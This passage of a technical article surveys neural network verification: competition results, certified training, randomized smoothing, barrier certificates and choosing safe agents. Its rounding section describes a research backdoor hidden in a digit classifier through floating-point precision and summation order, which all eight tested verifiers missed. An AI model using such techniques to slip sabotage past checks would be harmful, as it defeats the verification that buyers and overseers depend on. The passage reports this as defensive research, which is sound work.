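Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It answered 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and none of its answers turned out to be wrong.

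Progress since 2025 is uneven. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists several of the same benchmarks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 160 instances on the photo classifiers with 100 classes, up from 129 in 2025, and 66 on the object detector, up from 61. It solved fewer on the vision transformer, down from 125 to 123, and on traffic signs, down from 43 to 36. Some instances change from year to year, so the smaller differences mean little.

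### How small the proved regions are

α,β-CROWN solved every instance for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. The properties allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values of a photograph. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet 77 of their 200 instances remained unresolved. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. Transformers multiply together values computed from the input, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU.

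The transformers are also much smaller and less accurate than those in commercial use. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The property being checked allows each pixel value to change by at most 1/255, a single brightness step.

In the camera benchmark, the camera moves by as little as 0.00001 metres or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. If each proof covers 0.00001 metres on either side of a position, a path one metre long would need 50,000 proofs, and these would cover only one object in one room. The verifier also checks images the camera could never take, because it receives a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, and most combinations of values within those limits match no camera position. The proofs are therefore stronger than necessary, and some of the six violations may be impossible in practice.

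Proofs about text cover even less of the system. In the sentence benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and took the smallest box containing the resulting points. α,β-CROWN proved that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly in 418 cases and found a violation in 662, but nobody verified the language model. A violating point need not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording the designers didn't think of may lie outside the box.

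### Certified training

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. The attacks used in adversarial training may miss the worst change to an image, so the loss they find is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training instead minimizes an upper bound on that loss.

For each training image, the program takes the box of all allowed changes and passes it through the network with interval bounds. For every wrong label j this gives a number mⱼ, a guaranteed lower limit on how far the correct label's score stays ahead of label j's. The program then computes the usual classification loss from these limits:

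log(1 + Σⱼ e^(−mⱼ)).

For each wrong label j, let mⱼ be a lower bound on how far the correct label's score exceeds label j's under any allowed change to the input. No allowed change can produce a higher loss than the one computed from these bounds. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, which tends to produce networks with tight bounds. If every mⱼ is above 0, the bounds prove that no allowed change can alter the label.

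Interval bounds are loose, so training on them alone greatly reduces accuracy. MTL-IBP, the method behind the competition's "provable" classifiers, minimises a weighted average of the loss under attack and the loss computed from the bounds. Any guarantee comes from running a verifier on the trained network, one image at a time, and not from the training itself.

Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed this benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

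| Data and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

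At 8/255, the standard network misclassifies more than four in ten unchanged photographs, and the verifier can certify only 62% of those it gets right. The best adversarially trained network on the RobustBench leaderboard kept 75.28% accuracy under attack at the same limit, but that figure is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, with no proof that the remaining inputs are safe. The certified and attacked results also come from different networks, so the gap between them doesn't show how many adversarial inputs the attacks missed.

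The timeouts make it impossible to say which of the two networks at 2/255 is more robust. The standard network is robust on at least 66.0% of the images, and on as many as 72.6% if every timeout is counted as a success. The same range for the wide network is 60.3% to 74.6%. The wide network could therefore be more robust, but a developer who goes by certified accuracy would reject it.

### Randomized smoothing

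Another method works for networks of any size because it needs only their outputs. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the original network on every copy and returns the most common label.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ for each input value, and the network labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability p. An attacker now shifts the image by a Euclidean length r, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The probability of "cat" falls fastest if the border of the "cat" region is flat and the shift points straight at it. Even then it is still

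Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function from the theorems on geometry. This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), so no shorter change can alter the smoothed label. For σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to be estimated by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", p is at least 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, and the guaranteed distance is 0.95. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph has a length of 1.74, so the guarantee doesn't cover it at this noise level, even when all the copies get the same label. With σ = 0.5, the guarantee covers it if p is at least 99.975%, but more noise also makes the photographs harder to recognise.

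Smoothing gives a weaker guarantee than a verifier's proof because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't cover a product that runs the original network once per image.

### Nobody has written a safety property for images

Both methods certify the neighbourhoods of particular images. A certificate at 8/255 covers at most about one part in 10^3694 of the CIFAR-10 input domain, and certificates for all 10,000 test images would cover at most about one part in 10^3690. Most of the uncovered inputs are noise that no camera would record, but a new photograph will almost certainly be uncovered as well, because it will differ from every test image by far more than 8/255.

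Certified accuracy is an estimate of how often a proof would succeed on new images of the same kind. A guarantee for a particular new image requires running the verifier on that image. A successful proof shows that the network gives nearby images the same label. It can't show that the label is right, because the verifier has no correct label for the new image to check against.

A proof for the whole domain would need a rule such as "for every image that shows a pedestrian, the output must not be 'clear road'". Nobody has written such a rule in a form a verifier could use, because nobody can define mathematically which pixel combinations show a pedestrian. For the Turtlebot, a few limits on sensor readings were enough to write the rule. Without such a rule for images, image classifiers can't be used to test the June 2024 claim in its full sense, whatever their certified accuracy.

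Some researchers avoid the problem by using a second network to generate the images. In one competition benchmark, a generator produces the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers describing the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and a network that estimates the distance as one network with five inputs, and checks whether the estimate matches the true distance. α,β-CROWN proved that it does for 8 of 21 small input ranges and found violations in 12. With only five inputs, a proof for the whole domain is conceivable, but it would cover only images that this generator can produce, and real roads may look different.

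Even within a small neighbourhood of an input, the correct label can change, so a network can fail a robustness check and still be right. A slightly altered 0 may look like a 6, for example, which makes "6" a reasonable answer. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN finds are real mistakes. They used a group of other classifiers in place of a human expert and accepted any label that about 30% of the group chose. By this test, 48 of 695 counterexamples for one digit classifier were not mistakes. When the researchers looked at the images themselves, the number rose to 79, or 11%. For a photograph classifier, it rose from 12 to 35 of 615, or 6%. Most counterexamples for both classifiers were therefore real mistakes.

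### Rounding and hardware

A proof usually applies to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the network in a product rounds after every step, so its result can depend on the order of the steps. In single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Calculated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. They added a unit that computes such a sum and connected it so that one result leaves the classifier's labels unchanged and the other makes them wrong. One version had 98.11% accuracy in single precision and 0.11% in double precision. Another version was sensitive to the order of addition. With the same software and graphics card, its accuracy was 0.11% when it received images one at a time and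 98.11% in groups of ten.

They then ran eight verifiers on these networks. All eight missed both the backdoor that reacts to a precision other than the verifier's own and the most difficult of the three order-based backdoors, although the latter did not activate in any of the eight software and hardware set-ups the researchers tried.

These networks were sabotaged, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a unit that subtracts 2²⁴ from itself. The result matters most to a buyer who verifies a network from a supplier they don't trust. In an honestly trained network, rounding normally shifts the outputs by tiny amounts. A proof with a margin larger than the greatest possible shift holds on every machine, but a proof without a margin may not. For example, the repaired one-sensor robot outputs exactly 0 at a reading of 0.2, so any upward rounding error there would set it moving.

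Szász and colleagues offer no complete remedy. They expect sound proofs for running systems to require strong assumptions about the hardware and software, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers also round numbers in their calculations, which can produce false proofs. The standard protection is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The verifier PyRAT does this on ordinary processors but not on graphics cards, because the software library it uses there gives no control over rounding.

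In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) tested several verifiers on nine networks that encode logical puzzles with known answers. They switched off the attacks that verifiers usually run before attempting a proof. α,β-CROWN then wrongly reported two unsafe networks as proven safe on an ordinary processor and one on a graphics card. PyRAT made two such errors on a graphics card. With careful rounding, PyRAT made no such errors, but it solved only one of the nine networks within five minutes.

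In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN answered all 100 instances of this type correctly. Its good record may therefore depend partly on attacks that find a violation before the faulty part of the proof search begins. The puzzle networks are an extreme case because they are built to violate the property only at isolated points, where a slight error can hide the violation.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) introduced a test of verification tools on networks where attacks don't help. Its 26 networks were trained to fail at chosen inputs but resist attacks nearly everywhere else, which hid 206 counterexamples in total. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The 2026 competition included a 60-instance version of the benchmark, which α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in the competition was on this version, and NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it.

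False proofs go unnoticed when no verifier can find a counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances in one benchmark, compared with 123 for the next best tool. That benchmark cannot expose false proofs because its designers had removed the images with known adversarial inputs. In another benchmark, ACT found a violation in one of the eight instances that had them and received penalties on the other seven, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

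Rounding also affects counterexamples. In 2025 the organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They counted 62 incorrect results when they accepted only exact violations, and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Under the exact rule, the verifier NNV had the top score on the photo classifiers with 100 classes, with proofs for 190 of 200 instances. But α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples on 29 of the same 200, so the two verifiers earned points for contradictory answers on at least 19 instances. With the tolerance, exactly 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong.

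A tolerance on the input creates a different problem, because it allows counterexamples outside the property's input limits. If the rule forbids the one-sensor robot to move at readings up to 0.2, a tolerance of 0.001 would accept 0.2005 as a counterexample, even though the repaired robot is right to move there. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. The organisers run the network on each counterexample with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, any verifier that claimed a proof gets a penalty. If it violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the counterexample still earns full points but doesn't count against a verifier that claimed a proof.

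Contradictory answers can still both earn points under this rule. In a 50-instance cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least one instance.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but they currently have to take a proof on trust. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having verifiers write out their proofs. A small separate program could then check each step and catch bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but not differences between the network in the proof and the one running in the product.

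## Networks that have been proved safe on a whole domain

Unlike image classifiers, controllers with a few inputs often have a safety rule that a verifier can use, and verifiers have proved that some of these controllers follow their rule across the whole domain.

### Collision advice for drones

The ACAS Xu networks advise a drone on how to avoid another aircraft. Their five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the drone follows the one with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft come too close in height. They trained the networks to reproduce a large table of advice, without using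 rewards or a verifier.

In the 2026 competition, three verifiers answered all 186 questions about these networks. The results from Ladner and colleagues, sorted by property, are:

| Property | Networks | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 45 | 6 | 39 |
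| 3. No "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 4. No "clear of conflict" if it is straight ahead and moving away at a lower speed | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The right advice in particular encounters | 1 each | 4 | 0 |
| 7 and 8. Limits on turns when the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 each | 0 | 2 |

Most of the violations concern needless turns rather than collisions. Of the 47, 39 are violations of property 2, where a network rates "clear of conflict" as the worst advice although the other aircraft is far away. Properties 3 and 4 fail on the same three networks, which handle aircraft that will stay well apart in height for some time. "Clear of conflict" may be the right advice there, and Katz and colleagues did not originally apply these two properties to those networks. They also intended property 2 for only 36 networks,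 of which 34 break it. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* reports the same count.

Three of the 45 networks satisfy the first four properties. Reluplex took hours per network to prove property 1, whereas PyRAT, a later tool run on newer hardware, proved it for all 45 in less than three seconds each.

However, these properties constrain only a small part of what the networks do. Property 1 applies only when the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone is flying at 1,145 feet per second or faster. These conditions cover about 0.02% of the input domain. A network that satisfies the property does so for every input only because the property doesn't restrict its output on the other 99.98%.

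### Training that enforces a property

A developer who has written a safety property can train the network to satisfy it. Suppose the one-sensor robot's network outputs ReLU(w·d − b) and must output 0 for every reading d up to 0.2. If w is positive, the highest value that can enter the ReLU on this range is 0.2w − b, so the developer can add max(0, 0.2w − b) to the training loss. For the unsafe network, with w = 10 and b = 1.9, this term is 0.1. Once training has reduced it to 0, for example by raising b to 2, the network is safe on every input. The term covers the whole range rather than a sample of readings, so it cannot miss a narrow unsafe strip.

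Proving larger networks safe requires computed bounds, which may be too loose for a proof. In 2020, Lin, Zhu and colleagues introduced ART, a training method that splits the input region wherever the bounds are too loose. They applied it to ACAS Xu and reported provably correct networks with little loss of accuracy.

Later training can undo such a guarantee. To prevent this, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) certify a whole range of weights at once in *SAFEADAPT*. In the one-sensor example, every network with w between 8 and 10 and b between 2 and 2.5 is safe, because even the worst combination gives 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0. A developer can then train the robot for a new task with any reinforcement learning algorithm, as long as the program moves each weight back to the nearest permitted value after every update.

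Anisimov and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, including one where the agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Their method needs a label for every action that could lead to danger in the next step, but it doesn't need a full model of the environment. The retrained agents stayed safe on the original task, while agents retrained with a common method that only discourages large changes to the weights could lose the safe behaviour. These worlds have so few states that a program could check any single agent by trying every state, but one proof from the new method covers infinitely many networks. For deep networks the certified range may be very small, since interval bounds get looser with every layer.

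### Barrier functions and forward invariance

Checking one action at a time isn't always enough. Suppose a robot is at distance d from a wall and approaches it by v metres in the next step. It is braking, so v halves at every step:

d′ = d − v and v′ = v/2.

At d = 3 and v = 2 the robot isn't touching the wall, but the next distances are 1, 0 and −0.5, so it crashes on the third step. It needs a distance of 2v to stop, so if it starts from d = 4 at the same speed, it never hits the wall.

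A barrier function B turns this into a test of single steps. Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that state x is permitted, and let f(x) be the state that follows x under the controller. For every x in the state space, B must satisfy:

- if B(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0;
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The condition on f(x) is called forward invariance: once the system is in the region where B ≤ 0, it never leaves. Since every state in that region is permitted, the system stays safe forever. For the robot, h = −d and B = 2v − d. After one step, B becomes 2(v/2) − (d − v) = 2v − d, exactly what it was before, so both conditions hold. (The control barrier functions used in robotics also limit how fast B may rise, but a verifier can check them in much the same way.)

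Proving these conditions for every state shows that B correctly identifies the states from which the controller is safe, not that the controller is safe from all of them. If d ranges from 0 to 10 and v from 0 to 5, the condition 2v ≤ d holds in exactly half of the box. From the other half, the robot crashes even though the barrier function is perfect.

### Nine control tasks

When the dynamics are complicated, there may be no known formula for B, but a neural network can learn one. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) trains one network as the controller and another as the barrier function, then verifies the barrier. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses branch and bound to find parts of the state space where the conditions have not been proved, and trains further on data from those parts.

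Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this approach in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. Their network estimates the highest value that h will ever reach from a given state, which in the braking example is again 2v − d. They train it on random states, then search for states that break either condition, a thousand at a time, and retrain the network on the ones they find. When the search finds no more, a verifier checks the entire state space, and they retrain the network on any counterexample it finds.

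This produced a complete proof in all nine tasks:

| Task | State variables | Verifier runs | Time for final proof | Safe states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a line | 2 | 1 | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 1 | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Car keeping its lane | 4 | 4 | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 4 | 1 | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 1 | 171.5 s | 40% |
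| Point mass avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 4 | 48.2 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 2 | 311.9 s | 87% |
| Robot arm beside a wall | 6 | 15 | 5.5 s | 40% |

The verifier ran 30 times, each time after the search had stopped finding counterexamples. It found one in 21 of those runs, so the search had missed unsafe inputs, as it had for the Turtlebot agents.

The last column is needed because the two conditions have a trivial solution. If B is positive everywhere, the region where B ≤ 0 is empty, so both conditions hold but the certificate covers no states. Training on counterexamples pushes networks towards this solution because the easiest repair is to shrink the region. Without a countermeasure, the region for the robot arm disappeared, and the one for the cart with a pole shrank to 1.4% of the safe states. Yang and colleagues counter this by looking just outside the region for permitted states from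 which the next step leads into it. Adding such a state is always valid, so they train the network to include it.

They also train the networks to be easy to verify. An extra loss term penalises neighbouring states for activating different ReLUs, which leaves the network with fewer linear pieces. The final proof for the drone task took 2.9 seconds with this term, but the task exceeded the two-hour limit without it or a similar one.

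These results contradict the June 2024 claim only indirectly, because the proofs concern the certificate and not a trained policy. In eight of the tasks, the controller is a simple linear rule. The robot dog does use a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but instead of that policy, the verifier is given a second network that has learned to predict the dog's next state from recorded data. The other nonlinear tasks also use learned models of the dynamics, so the proofs apply to a real robot only as far as those models are accurate.

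Verification still made a difference for the dog. An earlier, unverified certificate marked a starting state as safe, but the dog hit an obstacle after starting there. The verified certificate correctly excluded that state.

### The same tasks in the 2026 competition

The competition includes these tasks as a benchmark called cersyve. For each task, Yang and colleagues supply one certificate from before the search for counterexamples and one from after it. Of the 12 instances in the 2026 edition, six were proved and six were violated. Ladner and colleagues don't label the instances by model, but we would expect an even split if every early certificate failed and every retrained one passed.

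If so, the benchmark clearly shows the violations that training on average error leaves behind. The early and retrained certificates have the same design and cover the same tasks, but only the retrained ones have had their counterexamples removed. The violations were also easy to find, because SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entry, found all six even though it proved no instance safe. Three verifiers solved all 12 instances, and α,β-CROWN completed most of its proofs within two seconds.

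### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

A controller may also have to bring the system to a target, such as a drone that should return to hovering after a gust of wind. A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system still has to go. It is 0 at the target state x* and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x* with V(x) < c.

If this holds and the region V(x) < c lies inside the box that the verifier checks, the region is part of the target's region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system approaches the target. Suppose a controller turns an error e into e² at each step. An error of 0.5 shrinks to 0.25 and then 0.0625, but an error of 2 grows to 4 and then 16. With V(e) = |e|, the inequality holds exactly when 0 < |e| < 1, so the largest possible c is 1.

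A stable system can still be unsafe, since a drone can hit a wall on its way back to hovering. But V never rises above c, so the region is forward invariant, and a system that starts there stays safe if the region contains only permitted states.

The competition tests this on a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables. Here the controller is a neural network, and the proof covers it together with the Lyapunov function and a learned model of the drone. Its designers used CT-BaB, a method that Shi, Hsieh and Zhang introduced in 2024. Like certified training for images, it trains on computed bounds and not only on sampled points, and it splits the input region where the bounds are too loose. (Also in 2024, Lujie Yang, Dai and colleagues had verified stable neural controllers for more general nonlinear dynamics.)

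Each instance covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, that the designers chose at random. The verifiers proved the required property on 68 of the 80 rings and found violations in the other 12. These results don't show how large the region of attraction is, because a stable region needs a proof for every ring inside it and the report doesn't give the locations of the violated rings. The networks have only about 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any instances. One reason may be that the required decrease in V shrinks near the target, which leaves little margin for loose bounds.

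### Conditions for a whole-domain proof

All of these proofs need a property written as inequalities. Proofs about a system's whole run also need a model of how the world responds to each action, which most reinforcement learning never produces. Marzari and colleagues point out that learned certificates add assumptions about the dynamics and "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", since the certificate is itself a network that needs a proof.

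Training a network with the proof in mind helps a great deal, as the drone task showed, but it isn't essential. The ACAS Xu networks and the 28 Turtlebot agents that passed every collision check were trained without it.

The June 2024 claim holds up best for networks trained on reward alone and used as they are. Under those conditions, few of the Turtlebot agents and none of the Jumping World or navigation agents passed their checks. The claim is weaker when a verifier helps to choose among versions of a network. That selection, with a little more ordinary training, was enough for most of König and colleagues' hill-climbing cars to pass. For networks trained with the proof in mind, the claim is wrong on the small tasks tested so far. However, those tasks are a favourable selection, and Yang and colleagues warn that their method can fail even when a valid certificate exists.

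Current methods can prove forward invariance or stability for systems with up to about six state variables. According to Yang and colleagues, most earlier methods handled fewer than four. Some handled eight, but only for systems described by a single equation, and two earlier studies with six variables needed hours of training and certified small regions. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the fast linear bounds of tools such as α,β-CROWN to barrier functions, which may raise the limit.

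Properties of a single decision are easier to verify. Marabou usually settled the Turtlebot's collision properties within seconds, although that network has nine inputs. The number of inputs is at best a rough guide to verification time. The final proof took 5.5 seconds for the robot arm, which has six state variables and linear dynamics, but 171.5 seconds for the cart with a pole, which has four state variables. Verification time in these tasks grew roughly in proportion to the number of linear pieces in the networks, and nonlinear dynamics add many pieces. Most of the time spent on the robot arm went to finding and removing counterexamples, which took 14 minutes because the few that remain are very sparse in a six-dimensional space.

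## Choosing a model when none is safe everywhere

For most tasks, no one can yet prove a network safe on every input, so a developer often has several trained networks that each fail some check, and may still have to deploy one. A verifier can help the developer choose among them. A shield, or a restriction on where the system operates, can then keep the remaining unsafe inputs from causing harm.

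### Why success rates are a poor guide

Success rates gave no reason to prefer the 28 Turtlebot agents that passed the collision checks to the other 752. Small differences in success rate also take many runs to detect. Each agent needs about 3,400 runs before a gap between 95% and 96% is twice its standard error. Even then, the gap doesn't show whether the failures were collisions or robots turning on the spot.

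A model with a high success rate can also have a large unsafe share. Of the nine agents that Corsi and colleagues trained for robot navigation, three succeeded in 98% of runs, and their unsafe shares were 2.1%, 4.5% and 6.5%. The other six succeeded in 94% to 96% of runs and had unsafe shares between 0.8% and 2.8%. Choosing by success rate would have meant picking one of the first three, whose average unsafe share was more than twice that of the other six. Nine agents from two training algorithms can't establish a general trade-off, but for these agents the success rate was no substitute for measuring the unsafe share.

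Tests also become less reliable when there are many candidates. Suppose a developer trains 250 agents that each collide in 1% of trials. About 37% of them, or roughly 90 agents, will complete 100 trials without a collision by luck. The developer would have to test the chosen agent again on fresh trials to get an unbiased estimate. A proof, by contrast, remains valid however many other agents the developer tried and rejected.

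### Filtering and ranking

A reasonable procedure is to discard every agent that breaks an essential property, rank the rest by unsafe share, and use performance only to choose between agents with similar shares. An agent that passes a property has an unsafe share of zero for it, so the ranking matters for properties that no candidate passes.

The order of the checks greatly affects the total computing time. Amir and colleagues ran all six properties on every Turtlebot agent because they also wanted to compare the training algorithms. About 450 of the full-circle queries reached the 12-hour limit without an answer, taking some 5,400 hours in total. A developer who needs only one good agent could run the collision checks first, since they usually take seconds. That would leave 28 agents and at most 56 full-circle queries, or 672 hours in the worst case.

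The developer can run a gradient attack before the verifier. Any violation the attack finds is real, so the developer can reject the agent at once, but only the verifier's result can justify accepting an agent.

None of the nine navigation agents passed, so a developer would have to rank them. The two with the smallest unsafe shares, 0.8% and 1.0%, did about equally well in ordinary runs, but the 1.0% agent collided less often when it started near its own unsafe inputs. The unsafe share is a good reason to reject the agent with 6.5%, but it shouldn't decide between the agents with 0.8% and 1.0%.

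A ranking also has to consider how much harm a violation does. A robot that turns needlessly in 5% of the domain may be preferable to one that hits people in 0.1% of it. Since the unsafe share can change a lot between snapshots of one training run, it's worth ranking the snapshots as well as the final agents.

### The bravery score

Two Turtlebot agents passed all six checks, but they behaved very differently. Amir and colleagues had noticed that some safe policies pass close to obstacles, while others make long detours and may never reach a target near a wall. They measured this with a "bravery" score, which they also computed with the verifier.

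In each query, the side sensors report free space, and the obstacle straight ahead is at most a distance D away. The verifier looks for an input within these limits on which the robot chooses FORWARD. Raising D only adds inputs, so the answer is UNSAT up to some distance and SAT beyond it. Amir and colleagues used binary search to find that distance between 0.18 and 1 metre with a precision of 0.01 metres, which takes about seven queries. The bravery score is the inverse of the distance found.

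One surviving model may move the robot forward when an obstacle is slightly more than 0.42 metres away. The other never does so when the obstacle is closer than 0.88 metres, which is almost the full one-metre range of the sensors. With the second model, the robot can't drive straight to a target half a metre in front of a wall. It moves 5 centimetres at a time and would stop at least 33 centimetres short, so it would have to approach from the side.

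The agent that moves closer to obstacles is the better choice. The collision property forbids FORWARD only when the obstacle is within 18.5 centimetres, so a distance of 42 centimetres leaves a margin of more than 23 centimetres. The score measures the shortest distance at which the agent can choose FORWARD, not its usual behaviour. It is useful only after the collision checks, because an agent that drives into walls would get the best score.

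### How many agents to train

If each agent passes independently with probability p, a developer has to train 1/p agents on average to get one that passes. The probability that n agents include at least one pass is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Two passes among 780 agents give p = 1/390, so one pass takes 390 agents on average. For a 95% chance of at least one, n has to be ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/390), or about 1,170. The number is much lower if the developer uses only PPO, which produced both survivors, or requires only the collision properties:

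| Agents and requirement | Passed | Agents per pass | Agents for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All algorithms, six properties | 2 of 780 | 390 | about 1,170 |
| PPO, six properties | 2 of 260 | 130 | about 390 |
| All algorithms, three collision properties | 28 of 780 | 28 | 82 |
| PPO, three collision properties | 24 of 260 | 11 | 31 |

The estimates for six properties are very uncertain because they rest on two agents. Even if all 780 agents were independent, two passes would be compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 108.

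The five snapshots from each training run share most of their training and tend to pass or fail together, so the agents were not independent. In the extreme case, five snapshots give no more information than one.

This affects the figure of 1,170 agents, which is 234 runs with five snapshots each. If the two survivors came from different runs, two of 156 runs succeeded, and 234 new runs would have a 95% chance of including another success. If both came from the same run, only one of 156 succeeded, and the chance falls to 78%. The developer would then need about 466 runs, or 2,330 agents, for a 95% chance.

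Snapshots are still worth keeping, since saving one takes almost no compute compared with a new training run. A snapshot may also preserve an agent from before it lost a property. But if the developer can verify only a fixed number of agents, new seeds offer more variety than extra snapshots.

### What a pass leaves open

An agent that passes every listed property can still fail in other ways. The Turtlebot's loop properties cover only loops in which the robot turns on the spot, so an agent that passes them could still drive around a pillar forever. The collision properties don't cover moving obstacles. Training more candidates doesn't help, because the verifier rejects agents only for violating listed properties.

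Combining agents that each pass verification can also produce one that fails, so the combined agent needs its own check. Suppose two robots face an obstacle. One scores FORWARD at 5, LEFT at 6 and RIGHT at 0, while the other scores them at 5, 0 and 6. Both turn away. If a developer averages their scores, FORWARD gets 5 and each turn gets 3, so the combined robot drives into the obstacle.

Further training has a similar effect. Anisimov and colleagues retrained their frozen-lake agents on a lake with holes in different places. After ordinary retraining, the agents chose safely in 88% of the original lake's dangerous positions, and 10% of their runs there avoided the holes. A common method that discourages changes to important weights raised these figures to 94% and 60%. Keeping the weights within the certified range raised both to 100%, and these agents still learned to cross the new lake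 every time.

In a second task, the agents had to collect apples without touching poisoned ones. After ordinary retraining, they chose safely in an average of 93% of the original dangerous positions. Every run on the original task was still safe, so running the agents would not have revealed that they no longer chose safely in all of those positions. The final check has to come after the last change to the weights.

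Retraining on the failures that a check has found can create new unsafe regions, and even when it helps on average, the worst failures may remain. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) scored agents in a racing game and on a robot by how well they followed rules such as a speed limit. The method uses only recorded runs and gives each run a number for each rule, positive if the run obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it. For a limit of 1 metre per second, for example, a run with a top speed of 0.9 could score 0.1, and one with a top speed of 1.3 could score −0.3.

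The researchers then changed the rewards to target the broken rules and trained the agents again. The share of runs that obeyed a rule rose by an average of 43.8% over six rules, and the total score improved for all of them. The worst violation became less severe for only three of the six, which a developer who looked only at the averages would have missed.

### Agreement among independently trained networks

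Sometimes nobody can write down the right property to verify, for example when a network must handle unfamiliar conditions in which the best action is unclear. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) proposed selecting networks that agree with one another. They reasoned that correct answers to the same input are usually similar, while mistakes can differ in many ways.

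For two networks N₁ and N₂, the method finds their largest disagreement anywhere in an input domain Ψ:

max over x in Ψ of d(N₁(x), N₂(x)),

where d measures the distance between two outputs. The developer joins the networks so that they receive the same input, then uses a verifier to ask whether their outputs can differ by at least α. A binary search over α finds the maximum to a chosen precision.

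Each network's score is its average disagreement with the others. Suppose networks A and B differ by at most 0.1, A and C by at most 0.9, and B and C by at most 0.8. The scores are 0.5 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.85 for C, so C is removed first. In the experiments, the method removed the 25% of networks with the highest scores in each round, recalculated the scores and continued until the remaining networks had similar scores.

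Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, tested this on four tasks. All the networks did well under their training conditions, but many failed when the conditions changed. The pole-balancing cart had to cope with a much longer platform, for example, and a program that controls internet traffic faced initial sending rates of up to eight times a link's capacity, compared with at most 1.5 times in training. The networks for the arithmetic task had to add two of ten numbers, with a range 100 times as wide as in training:

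| Task | Candidates | Good under new conditions | Selected | Good among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
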